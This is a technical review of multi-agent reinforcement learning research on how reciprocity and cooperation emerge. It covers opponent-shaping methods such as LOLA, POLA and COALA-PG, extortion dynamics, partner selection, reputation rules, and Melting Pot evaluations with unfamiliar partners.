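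The agent can influence the partner's step, because V₂ depends on θ₁ as well. Foerster and colleagues differentiate this expression with respect to θ₁, holding ∂V₁/∂θ₂ constant, and get the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first two terms are the naive update. In the new term, the first factor measures how much the agent gains when the partner's policy changes, and the second measures how much the agent's own policy alters the direction of the partner's learning.

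The simplified player shows why this favours tit for tat. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability y, whatever the agent does. The agent's average payoff is −2 + 2y − (a + ry), and the partner's is −2 + 2(a + ry) − y. The partner's learning step is therefore η(2r − 1), so it learns to cooperate more if r is above one half. The table gives the forces on the agent's two settings.

| Setting | Naive gradient | LOLA's extra term |
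|---|---|---|
| **a (cooperation after a defection)** | −1 | 0 |
| **r (extra cooperation after cooperation)** | −y | 2η(2 − r) |

A naive learner lowers both a and r. A LOLA agent also lowers a, because cooperating after a defection reduces its payoff and doesn't affect what its partner learns. But if η is 1, r always rises, because the extra term for r is at least 2 and the lost payoff is at most 1. The agent ends with a = 0 and r = 1, which is tit for tat apart from the first move. If η is very small, the extra term is too weak and the agent learns to defect.

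### How well LOLA worked

Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, first with exactly calculated returns and then with returns estimated from sampled games.

| Returns | Two naive learners: reward per round | Two LOLA agents: reward per round | LOLA agents' rate of tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact** | −1.98 | −1.06 | 81% |
| **Sampled** | −1.98 | −1.17 | 66% |

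The naive learners also scored about 20% on the tit-for-tat measure, even though they defected in every situation, so the measure probably gives some credit for partial matches. The rewards are clearer evidence. LOLA agents earned close to −1, the reward for full cooperation, while naive learners earned close to −2, the reward for full defection.

A selfish agent also has a reason to adopt LOLA. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent earned −1.28, while another naive learner earned −1.99. Against a LOLA agent, a LOLA agent earned −1.04, while a naive learner earned −1.54. Foerster and colleagues also tested an agent that assumed its partner was using LOLA. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 of an ordinary LOLA agent, so the extra anticipation brought no advantage. They note that agents that search more widely than these gradient methods might be better at exploiting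 LOLA.

In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to the parameters of their partner's neural network. When they had to estimate the partner's policy from its actions, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from naive learners, which took coins of both colours indiscriminately.

### Repairing LOLA

Two neural networks can have different weights and still behave identically. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that a single LOLA update can turn two such networks into very different policies, and that LOLA with neural networks often ends in permanent defection even in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their version, POLA, penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in weights. It looks for the new policy π₁′ that maximises

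V₁(π₁′, π₂′) − βD(π₁, π₁′)

where D measures how differently the old and new policies behave, β sets the size of the penalty, and π₂′ is the partner's response, which the agent predicts in a similar way. Policies that behave alike then receive updates that behave alike. An agent usually can't compute this exactly, but practical approximations learned to reciprocate more reliably than LOLA.

LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. COLA tries to make the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent. *LOQA* (2024) summarises another fix, which blends LOLA with a more stable method with stronger convergence guarantees.

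LOLA also looks only a short way ahead and requires knowledge of how its partner learns. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed both limits by treating the partner's learning as a "meta-game" in which each turn is a whole episode of the original game. Their agent, M-FOS, observes both players' latest policies, chooses its policy for the next episode, and receives that episode's return as its reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn to steer a partner over 100 updates without a formula for the partner's learning. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) presents a simpler version, SHAPER, in which one network with a long memory both plays the game and shapes the partner.

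LOQA and a related method called Advantage Alignment work from estimates of what each action is worth to the partner. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average in that situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula that Advantage Alignment uses in place of the ordinary advantage Aᵢ(t):

Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ [Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} Aᵢ(k)] Aⱼ(t)

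The square bracket is a running total of how much better than expected things have recently gone for agent i. If the total is positive, the agent gets extra credit for actions that help its partner, and if it is negative, the agent gets extra credit for actions that harm its partner. Suppose βγ is 0.5 and an action has an advantage of −0.6 for the agent and 1 for the partner. With a total of 2, the action scores −0.6 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.4, so the agent learns to take it more often. With a total of −2, it scores −1.6.

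This is very close to the Reciprocator's reward, which multiplies the balance of past help and harm by the agent's effect on its partner. Zhou and colleagues added that reward by design, whereas in Advantage Alignment the same kind of product follows from a selfish agent trying to influence a partner that acts on its own value estimates. The formula also works with more than two agents, but each agent needs information about the others' rewards.

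LOQA and Advantage Alignment both proved hard to reproduce. Lee and colleagues tried to repeat the published results in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma before admitting methods to their 2026 tournament. LOQA succeeded on one of three random seeds with the settings in its paper and on none with those in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed on all six seeds, but the researchers had to guess some of the setup because its paper doesn't give the payoffs and no code was released for that experiment.

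*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a newer method in which an agent tries to influence its partner's beliefs instead of its partner's policy parameters. The method improved behaviour in some controlled tests, but in hidden-role games the results depended heavily on how well the agent estimated future rewards and on the size of its updates.

### Learning-aware policy gradients

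*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gave an agent a memory that spans many episodes with the same partner. A naive partner updates its policy between episodes, while the learning-aware agent tries to maximise its total reward over the series. The learning-aware agent can learn by trial and error, without seeing the partner's policy or learning rule, that treating the partner well in an early episode raises its own reward in later ones.

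The difficult part is assigning credit when the partner learns from many games at once. Suppose the partner plays 16 games in parallel and averages over them before each update. A single action in one game has little effect on that update, but the update then changes the partner's play in all 16 games. With B parallel games, the researchers' method, COALA-PG, credits an action with

(1/B) × (reward in the rest of this episode of this game + reward in later episodes of all B games)

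M-FOS leaves out the factor 1/B for the current episode, which gives immediate reward B times too much weight. With 16 games, the agent may never learn that shaping its partner increases its own reward.

Meulemans and colleagues tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma played over 20 episodes of ten rounds each. Against naive learners, agents trained with COALA-PG earned much more than those trained with the M-FOS formula. The COALA-PG agents defected little in the early episodes, while their partner was learning to cooperate, and exploited that cooperation towards the end. The M-FOS agents defected from the start.

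### How mutual extortion can become cooperation

The policies that learning-aware agents use against naive learners resemble the extortion strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner makes cooperation its partner's best option but keeps most of the benefit.

The simplified player can do this with an r somewhere between one half and 1. Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs that are 2 higher than Foerster and colleagues', so each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The table shows the average rewards when the agent never cooperates after a defection and its partner always cooperates.

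| Agent's rate of cooperation after cooperation (r) | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| **1 (tit for tat)** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **0.8** | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| **0.6** | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Even in the last row, the partner earns more than the 0 it would get by always defecting, so a naive learner learns to cooperate.

Two extortioners do badly together at first. Suppose both have r = 0.6 and cooperate after a defection with probability a = 0.1. Each cooperates only a quarter of the time and earns 0.25 per round. But each faces a partner with an r above one half, so cooperating more often raises its own reward. If one of them raises its a to 0.2, its reward rises to 0.28 and its partner's to 0.47. Selfish learning therefore leads both towards cooperation, although the same learning leads two random players towards defection.

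Meulemans and colleagues found this pattern when they calculated the returns exactly. Agents first learned to extort naive learners, then became cooperative when two of these extorting agents trained against each other. Cooperation also emerged in mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents, even when the agents began by always defecting, but not in groups of only learning-aware agents. Playing against naive learners gives learning-aware agents a reason to become responsive, and playing against each other then gives them a reason to stop extorting.

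This also explains why looking further ahead can hurt LOLA agents. Two LOLA agents cooperated when each simulated a few of its partner's learning steps, but failed to cooperate when each simulated many, such as 20. The simulated partner starts from the real partner's current policy. After a few steps it still resembles another shaper, but after many it has become a naive learner that is easy to shape, so each agent learns to extort it. Both agents then try to extort each other. Adding more of the ordinary gradient, which treats the partner's current policy as fixed, improved the agents' results.

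### A test in a small Cleanup

Meulemans and colleagues also designed CleanUp-lite, the small two-player version of Cleanup that Morri and colleagues later used. At each step, a new patch of dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35. If there are P patches, a new apple appears with probability 1 − P/3, and none appear once P reaches 3. The game starts with three patches. A zap succeeds 90% of the time if the other player is within two squares.

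COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the other methods, both against naive learners and against one another. They got naive partners to zap less and do more of the cleaning. The naive partners also earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because there was less dirt and more time to harvest. Pairs of COALA-PG agents zapped each other even less and divided the cleaning more fairly.

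In the experiment where learning-aware agents cooperated, each naive learner started as a copy of one of these agents because learning the game from scratch would have taken too many episodes. Each series lasted only five episodes of 64 steps. Three-quarters of the partners that the learning-aware agents met in training were naive.

Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the mixed-group result in the simpler Prisoner's Dilemma and failed. They rebuilt COALA-PG, which has no released code. Their version learned to shape naive learners, as the original did, but it scored only 0.035 in mixed groups, below the 0.5 they required to count the result as reproduced. Details of their reconstruction could explain the failure, but the cooperation seems harder to obtain than the extortion.

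### Learning about a partner within one game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed the naive learners. Their agents use in-context learning, adjusting their behaviour during a game by remembering what has happened. Their network weights change only between games, through ordinary reinforcement learning.

Each game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. An agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple partner. The simple partner cooperated with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

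No single policy does well against all these simple partners. Defecting is best against a partner whose moves don't depend on the agent's, while cooperating is best against one that reciprocates strongly. The agent therefore has to work out from its partner's moves how the partner responds, and adapt before the game ends.

Weis and colleagues took this process apart in three steps, with ten random seeds for each:

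1. They trained an agent against the simple partners only. It learned to recognise each partner's strategy and switch to the best response within a game.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion. It could teach the frozen agent to cooperate during the game, then take the larger share of the reward.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative within a game, and the later weight updates reinforced the change until both cooperated.

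In the full experiment, all of this happened at once, and the agents learned to cooperate with one another. Cooperation in this setup depends on agents being open to extortion, and either of two changes made them defect instead. Removing the simple partners left the agents no reason to learn to adapt. Telling each agent whom it faced meant that it didn't have to learn from its partner's behaviour, so its partner had less to gain by trying to shape it.

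The researchers trained agents with two methods. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own actions. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, then favours the actions that lead to higher rewards. The method draws on a theory from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). In this theory, agents that predict their own behaviour can reason about others that run similar algorithms, which lets them cooperate in ways that ordinary agents can't.

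The A2C agents also cooperated in the full experiment, although they make no self-predictions. This supports extortion over self-prediction as the explanation for the cooperation. A2C was less stable in the third step, where some pairs moved towards cooperation and later fell back to defection. Its extortioner scored about 1.25 per round against its frozen partner, compared with about 0.9 for the predictive agent, where mutual cooperation scores 1.

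### When shaping becomes exploitation

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* defines shaping as acting to manipulate how another player learns. This definition does not require the other player to benefit. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS agents that train against naive learners commonly exploit them, while two M-FOS agents that train together learn to reciprocate.

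Lee and colleagues measured both tendencies in their tournament. The table gives average rewards per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gave each agent 3 and mutual defection gave each 1. The last column shows each method's score when playing with a copy of itself, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before. DUOS is the researchers' own learning rule, which they found by automated search instead of designing it by hand. The LOLA and POLA agents had to estimate their partner's policy from its actions.

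| Method | Reward against a naive learner | Naive learner's reward | Score with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DUOS** | 3.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| **M-FOS** | 3.88 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| **POLA** | 3.75 | 1.26 | 0.06 |
| **SHAPER** | 3.53 | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| **LOLA** | 2.90 | 2.60 | 0.43 |

The naive learner earned less against DUOS than it would have from mutual defection. Both players began by cooperating in about half the rounds, but by the end the naive learner was cooperating in 93% and DUOS in 16%. DUOS exploited its partner by changing its own behaviour as the partner learned, rather than by following a fixed policy. The naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds when it faced DUOS's final policy from the start.

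The tournament only partly supports a possible defense of shaping, that two shapers restrain each other, as in Meulemans and colleagues' and Weis and colleagues' experiments. Neither M-FOS nor SHAPER could exploit the other, but they earned just 1.42 and 1.35 when they met, much closer to the payoff for mutual defection than for cooperation. In Chicken, where both would have earned 3 by swerving, they mostly crashed and earned 0.06 and 0.26.

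Both had trained only against naive learners. A version of M-FOS trained first against naive learners and then gradually moved to other M-FOS agents. When two of these agents met in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each earned 2.99 per round, which is almost full cooperation. To cooperate, agents therefore need experience with partners that can shape them as well as the ability to shape others.

DUOS appears to combine the two tendencies, since it exploited naive learners and cooperated with copies of itself in 93% of rounds. But its training was not purely selfish, because in games between copies, each received the pair's average reward and so had a direct reason to help the other. In the game Coins, DUOS did not learn to shape its opponent's learning and behaved like an ordinary learner.

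Mistakes can also turn mutual adaptation into conflict. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies agents that infer a partner's intentions from its actions when some of those actions are accidental. If accidents convince one agent that its partner is hostile, it retaliates. The partner correctly recognises this hostility and retaliates too, and the two can get stuck in conflict. Against tit for tat, the same accidents caused only temporary trouble, because tit for tat has no beliefs about its partner that an accident could change.

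## What conditions make reciprocity emerge across a population?

Learning-aware agents learn to reciprocate because they account for how their partners learn. Ordinary reinforcement learners can also learn to reciprocate under some training conditions, even without a reward for doing so. Researchers have varied whom agents meet, what agents know about one another, and whose rewards count during training.

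### Random loyalties during training

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) began by noting that an agent playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma will learn to watch each partner and copy its moves if half its partners always defect and the other half play tit for tat. Selfish agents that train together don't encounter this mix of partners, because they all end up defecting.

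Baker's method, randomised uncertain social preferences (RUSP), creates the missing variety. At the start of each training episode, it splits the agents into random groups, and agents in the same group share rewards in random proportions. Agent i learns from

uᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ

where rⱼ is agent j's reward from the game and Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives it. Each agent's weights add up to 1, and an agent alone in its group keeps only its own reward.

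In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own reward by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. If an agent puts weight w on its own reward and 1 − w on its partner's, cooperating changes its weighted total by 4(1 − w) − 2w = 4 − 6w, which is a gain if w is below two thirds. With two agents, Baker's sampling rules give about three in eight agents a w below this threshold.

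Each agent sees only its own noisy reading of the true weights, along with a measure of how noisy that reading is. An agent with a poor reading can learn more from its partner's behaviour. If the partner cooperates, the two are probably in the same group, where helping the partner also raises the agent's own total, so the agent learns to cooperate with partners who cooperate. Once some agents respond this way, even a selfish partner gains by cooperating with them.

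Baker tested the agents in the original game, without the shared rewards or the noise. They cooperated with copies of themselves, while agents that had trained selfishly defected. They also defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so their cooperation was conditional.

Baker also varied the training to find out what produced this result:

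| Training | Result in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|
| **Different readings and noise levels for each agent** | Cooperation and reciprocity |
| **Different readings, same noise levels** | Cooperation, but often with steady defectors too |
| **Same readings and noise levels** | Defection |
| **Near-equal sharing within groups, no noise** | No reciprocity |

Reciprocity was also much more stable when training games sometimes included earlier versions of the agents. In most of the experiments, each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced in a training game by a random earlier version of itself. This probably helps because agents in a population that has become cooperative would otherwise have no defectors to practise against.

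### Reputation and teams

Baker also looked for indirect reciprocity, in which an agent treats a partner according to how that partner has treated others. Three agents trained together, and in each round a random pair played while the third watched.

In one test, Baker replaced one agent with a program that either always cooperated or always defected. The agent under test didn't play until the last round, when it first met this program. It usually cooperated if the program always cooperated and defected if the program always defected. Neither selfish learners nor agents trained with shared rewards but no noise learned to do this.

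A harder test was whether an agent could remember a good partner. Agent A played a few rounds with agent B, then B played a program that always defected, and finally A played both. In some runs, A cooperated with B up to 60% more than with the program, but this result was far from reliable. Agents learned to favor the earlier partner only if they had trained with noise and played many games against past versions of the agents.

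Baker tested team formation in Prisoner's Buddy, a game in which five agents repeatedly choose partners. If two agents choose each other, both get 2. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Agents can also sit out and get nothing. If Alice leaves Bob and pairs with Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, Alice gets 3 that round instead of 2. Selfish learners formed no teams, while RUSP agents formed pairs that often lasted for nearly the whole episode.

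The results were less convincing in Oasis, a simulated physical world with three agents and enough food for two. Agents could attack one another, and a dead agent stayed out of play for 100 steps. When the agents had trained with high noise, one of them suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had teamed up against it. But agents that trained in fixed teams did better. NeurIPS accepted the paper, and its *Meta Review* (2020) describes the approach as compelling but questions its robustness and theoretical basis. It also notes that rewards and total deaths in Oasis looked much the same under every training method.

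RUSP also raised collective reward in Cleanup and Harvest, but the noise made no difference there. Baker didn't report tests of reciprocity in those two games, so the evidence that uncertainty produces reciprocity comes mainly from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Choosing a partner

Agents that choose their own partners can learn to reciprocate without ever sharing rewards. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), each agent in a population chose a partner every round for one game of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the chosen agent couldn't refuse. Agents saw only one another's last action, so each had only four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, or the reverse of tit for tat.

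With random pairing, the agents learned to defect. When they could choose, they went through four phases:

1. For about 2,500 episodes, agents chose partners poorly. Cooperating didn't attract better partners, so almost all of them learned to defect.
2. They then learned to choose partners that had just cooperated, and mostly exploited them. But cooperators were also getting more games, and some of these games paid off.
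3. From about episode 5,000, more agents learned to retaliate. Exploitation became less common, and by episode 10,000 mutual cooperation was the most frequent outcome. By then, about 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most agents played something like tit for tat, and most games ended in mutual cooperation.

This tit for tat is partly indirect reciprocity, since agents often respond to what a partner last did to someone else. An agent that punishes a defector also gets a defection on its own record, so others are less likely to choose it next time. In the third phase, unconditional cooperators earned the most, although they relied on the tit-for-tat agents to limit defection.

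The outcome also depended on how often agents acted at random. With too little randomness, they failed to reach cooperation even with twice as many episodes. With too much, they went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out mathematically when leaving a partner helps. Each agent in their model learns a single probability of cooperating and can't adjust it to its partner. Cooperating costs it c and gives the partner b. If pairs always stay together or always separate, the population ends up defecting. Under a rule called out for tat, a pair stays together only if both agents cooperate. In an episode of two rounds, the gain from cooperating is then

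b × Var − 2c

where Var is the variance of the cooperation probabilities across the population. If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is zero, and no partner is worth keeping. The variance reaches its maximum of 1/4 when half the agents always cooperate and half never do, so b has to be more than eight times c. (The paper says four times, but its formula implies eight.) Longer episodes relax this requirement. As in Baker's training, agents have a reason to tell partners apart only if partners differ.

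### How much do agents need to know?

In a large population, an agent is unlikely to know what everyone did last. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits what agents know when they choose partners. In the strictest version, an agent remembers only the last action each other agent took against it. In another, one random bystander also watches each game and remembers what both players did.

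| What agents knew | Games ending in mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| **Own experience only** | Below 20% |
| **Own experience only, with chosen agents also learning about partner choice** | Above 40% |
| **Everyone's last action, 30% of the time** | About 85% |
| **One observer per game, 30 agents** | Above 90% |
| **One observer per game, 50 agents** | About 85% |
| **Two observers per game, 50 agents** | Above 90% |

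Agents that relied only on their own experience tended to return to partners they already knew. They chose an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, which left them few alternatives if a familiar partner changed its strategy. With one observer per game, agents chose an average of 4.26 different partners. Tit-for-tat agents also attracted more partners, which helped them survive and punish defectors.

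In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) tested what happens when agents know nothing about a new partner. Twenty agents started in random pairs. After each game, either partner could leave, and both then got new random partners. Agents could learn to treat strangers differently from partners they had already played.

Most agents learned to defect in the first game with a new partner and stay anyway. After that, they mostly cooperated or played tit for tat, and many left partners that defected. The initial defection acts as a "hazing period". An agent that exploits its partner and leaves will probably face another defection from its next partner, so an established partnership is worth keeping. About 75% of games eventually ended in mutual cooperation. When agents could also learn a separate policy for the second game, they tended to extend the hazing, and mutual cooperation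 reached only about 60%.

### Which reputation rules work?

Agents can rely on public reputations instead of observing each other directly. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that reputations alone did not lead learning agents to cooperate, but reputations combined with intrinsic rewards did.

Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with 500 agents that met at random and saw only their own and their partner's reputations. After each game, a central rule judged each agent by what it had done and by its partner's reputation. Four of the rules were:

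| Rule | Defecting against a bad partner | Defecting against a good partner | Cooperating with a bad partner | Cooperating with a good partner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Defection |
| **Shunning** | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Defection |
| **Simple standing** | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| **Stern judging** | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |

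Both successful rules let an agent punish a bad partner without losing its good reputation. Under image scoring, punishment damages the punisher's reputation, which is the same problem tit-for-tat agents had in the partner-choice experiment.

Even under the successful rules, the population moved to cooperation only after enough agents had begun to treat good and bad partners differently. Stern judging required fewer such agents than simple standing. Random variation in learning updates helped agents reach this tipping point, as did learning rates that depended on how often an agent had tried each action in each situation.

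*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* calculates that, under image scoring, a population that cooperates only with good partners is stable if γq > c/b, where γ is the discount factor and q is the chance of seeing a partner's reputation. If b is three times c and γ is 0.9, agents have to see their partners' reputations more than 37% of the time. This result is compatible with the failure of image scoring in Chiva Gil's experiment, because the calculation assumes that agents always defect against bad partners and learn only how to treat good ones.

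### Agents that repair each other's machines

In *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity*, Bakker, Everett and colleagues (2021) found reciprocity in a richer world called Supply Chain, where cooperating takes a series of movements. Goods pass along a line of four processing centres, each belonging to one agent. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each item it processes, but each time its centre has a 25% chance of breaking down. Goods can't get past a broken centre. Repairing it takes two agents, and the helper has to leave its own centre.

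The agents trained with A3C, each for its own reward, and took random places in the line. In a typical run, mutual care developed as follows:

1. The agents learned to process goods. The first in line earned the most, because the others received nothing when a centre before theirs broke down.
2. The second agent learned to help repair the first agent's centre, which restored its own supply.
3. The first agent learned to help in return, because the second had no reason to keep the goods moving if its own centre was broken. The fourth agent began to help the third.
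4. The third agent learned to help the fourth.

To test whether this care was conditional, Bakker and colleagues replaced the third agent with one that had never learned to help. The replacement had trained in an environment where centres soon repaired themselves. It didn't help the fourth agent, and the fourth agent stopped helping it.

The fourth agent's help was therefore conditional, but the agent may not have been responding to its neighbour's behaviour. Its own centre was broken, so it had nothing to gain from a new supply of goods. The test would have been clearer if someone else had repaired the fourth agent's centre while the third agent still refused to help.

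Mutual care also depended on the agents needing one another. When centres could repair themselves, reciprocity fell and group reward didn't significantly improve. In a branched version of the chain, one agent was alone at the end of a branch, so no other agent depended on its centre. It earned about 4 per episode, while the two agents on the other branch, who helped each other, earned 56 and 49. Agents that always had the same place in the chain also failed to learn to help. Bakker and colleagues suggest that they settled for the small reward from staying at their own centres.

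### Can agents do without any of these conditions?

Repeated contact gives a partner time to respond. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 agents on networks where each played random neighbours. In random networks with more than about a fifth of all possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Son and colleagues suggest that an agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet similar opponents in succession, so it gains less from cooperating with opponents that retaliate. Defection also spreads faster when agents are fewer links apart. In networks with an average of four neighbours per agent, mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average distance between agents was over 3.5 links, but exceeded 90% when it was under 3.

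Repeated contact doesn't necessarily produce tit for tat, though. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* shows that two learners who keep meeting can't settle on it. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a patient agent does better by always cooperating and an impatient one by always defecting. The two learners can settle on win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. In the partner-choice experiment, tit for tat may have lasted because the agents kept meeting some defectors.

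Public reputations can make up for a lack of repeated contact, as Chiva Gil's randomly matched agents show, and they make it unnecessary to recognise individuals. Knowing who a partner is can reduce cooperation if the agent knows little about how that partner behaves. When Son and colleagues let agents choose partners and see only their last action, adding each partner's identity cut mutual cooperation to below 30%. A defector could succeed by learning to exploit one victim, while a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately. When agents saw both identities and the last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and adding identities no longer made a significant difference.

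Agents need less information about one another to cooperate if defection damages the environment they share. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* describes a game in which any defection makes cooperation less productive in the next round. Agents that see only the state of the environment can still learn to cooperate, but they are responding to the environment rather than reciprocating.

The chance to leave matters most when agents have no other way to respond to a defector. The randomly matched agents in *Defection at First Sight* learned to defect when they couldn't leave. The agents in Supply Chain couldn't leave their neighbours, but they could stop repairing their neighbours' centres.

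## Does the cooperation hold up with unfamiliar partners and in new settings?

Most of the successes so far come from self-play or from agents that trained together. Such agents can settle on arrangements that work only among themselves, such as who cleans the river. If all of them have learned to cooperate, none tries to exploit the others, so a gullible agent can score as well as a careful one. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines an agent as robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. Cooperators in self-play never see that evidence. Eccles and colleagues' innovator stopped cleaning when copies of itself replaced the imitators, so its cooperation depended on its partners.

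### Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced a test with strangers. Researchers may train their agents in a game however they like. They then place the agents in scenarios alongside unfamiliar bots, and the agents can't learn any further. The score is the average return of the tested agents, leaving out the bots. The first version had 21 games and about 85 scenarios of three main kinds:

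- **Resident:** the tested agents are the majority, and a few bots join them.
- **Visitor:** the bots are the majority.
- **Universalization:** every player is a copy of one tested agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

Leibo and colleagues trained most of the bots with special rewards for particular behaviours, such as cleaning the river. They used simple code to combine some of these behaviours, for example into a bot that cleans only when others clean.

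They then compared selfish learners with learners that shared the group's reward. The table gives results for A3C agents in three games. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, eight players gather "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and a player's mix of tokens determines how it plays when it meets another player.

| Game | Partners | Selfish agents | Reward-sharing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Their own training group | 7.1 | 20.0 |
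| | Seven unconditional cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| | Seven grim reciprocators | 52.3 | 8.7 |
| **Harvest (open map)** | Their own training group | 16.1 | 51.2 |
| | Two greedy bots among 16 players | 16.1 | 16.4 |
| | Six greedy bots among 16 players | 16.7 | 5.5 |
| **Cleanup** | Their own training group | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| | Three free riders among seven players | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| | Four altruists among seven players | 91.5 | 380.3 |

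Each column comes from a single training run per game, so small differences mean little, but the large ones show that the cooperation was fragile. In Harvest, two greedy bots removed almost all the benefit of sharing rewards, and with six, the reward-sharing agents did worse than the selfish ones.

Exploitation can't explain all of these losses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reward-sharing agents earned 20.0 with one another but only 5.7 among unconditional cooperators, who rarely defect. The reward-sharing agents may have come to rely on their own group's way of finding partners and starting games.

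The grim reciprocators cooperate until partners have defected against them twice, then defect against everyone for the rest of the episode. Selfish visitors earned six times as much as reward-sharing ones, although Leibo and colleagues expected that a visitor would probably do best by cooperating until near the end. Bots that retaliated after a single defection cut the selfish visitors' return to 32.9, still far above the reward-sharing visitors' 9.1. Because the bots punish everyone, a visitor can exploit several of them before the retaliation spreads, and it suffers only part of the resulting loss.

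In Cleanup, selfish agents did badly even among altruists, where they only had to eat. No apples had grown during their training, so they probably had little practice at picking them. Reward-sharing agents trained with another algorithm, V-MPO, scored 188.6 in their own group. Their score fell to 28.4 when free riders joined and to 13.5 when every player was a copy of the same agent. Copies of a specialised cleaner or eater can't divide the work.

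Across all the games combined, reward-sharing agents did worse than selfish ones. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) found the same with more than 50 games, over 250 scenarios and three training runs per game. Sharing rewards still helped in several dilemmas, including Cleanup, the Prisoner's Dilemma and open Harvest.

Other results changed between versions. A3C ranked last of the three algorithms in 2021, but a modified version ranked first in 2022. The researchers think this was mainly because they had added a component that rescales rewards. They also warn that high scores in Coins are misleading. Scores run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best, and an agent acting at random did so badly in Coins that the other methods all scored well, even though none had learned to cooperate.

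The published baselines in both versions are selfish and reward-sharing learners, with no inequity-averse agents, imitators or learning-aware agents. Some studies also use the games without the unfamiliar partners, including *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of communication between agents.

### A contest that rewarded the wrong skills

In 2023, researchers ran a public contest with four Melting Pot games, including Cleanup and the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation in 51 unseen scenarios, and that eight of them beat the best earlier baseline. The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game by hand instead of training its agents.

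The organisers wanted agents that could achieve their own goals while benefiting the group. But they ranked teams only by the returns of the tested agents, and many high-scoring teams left the bots badly off. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team knocked out the only stranger and then shared its territory. The top two teams also ranked highest because of a few games and did very poorly in others.

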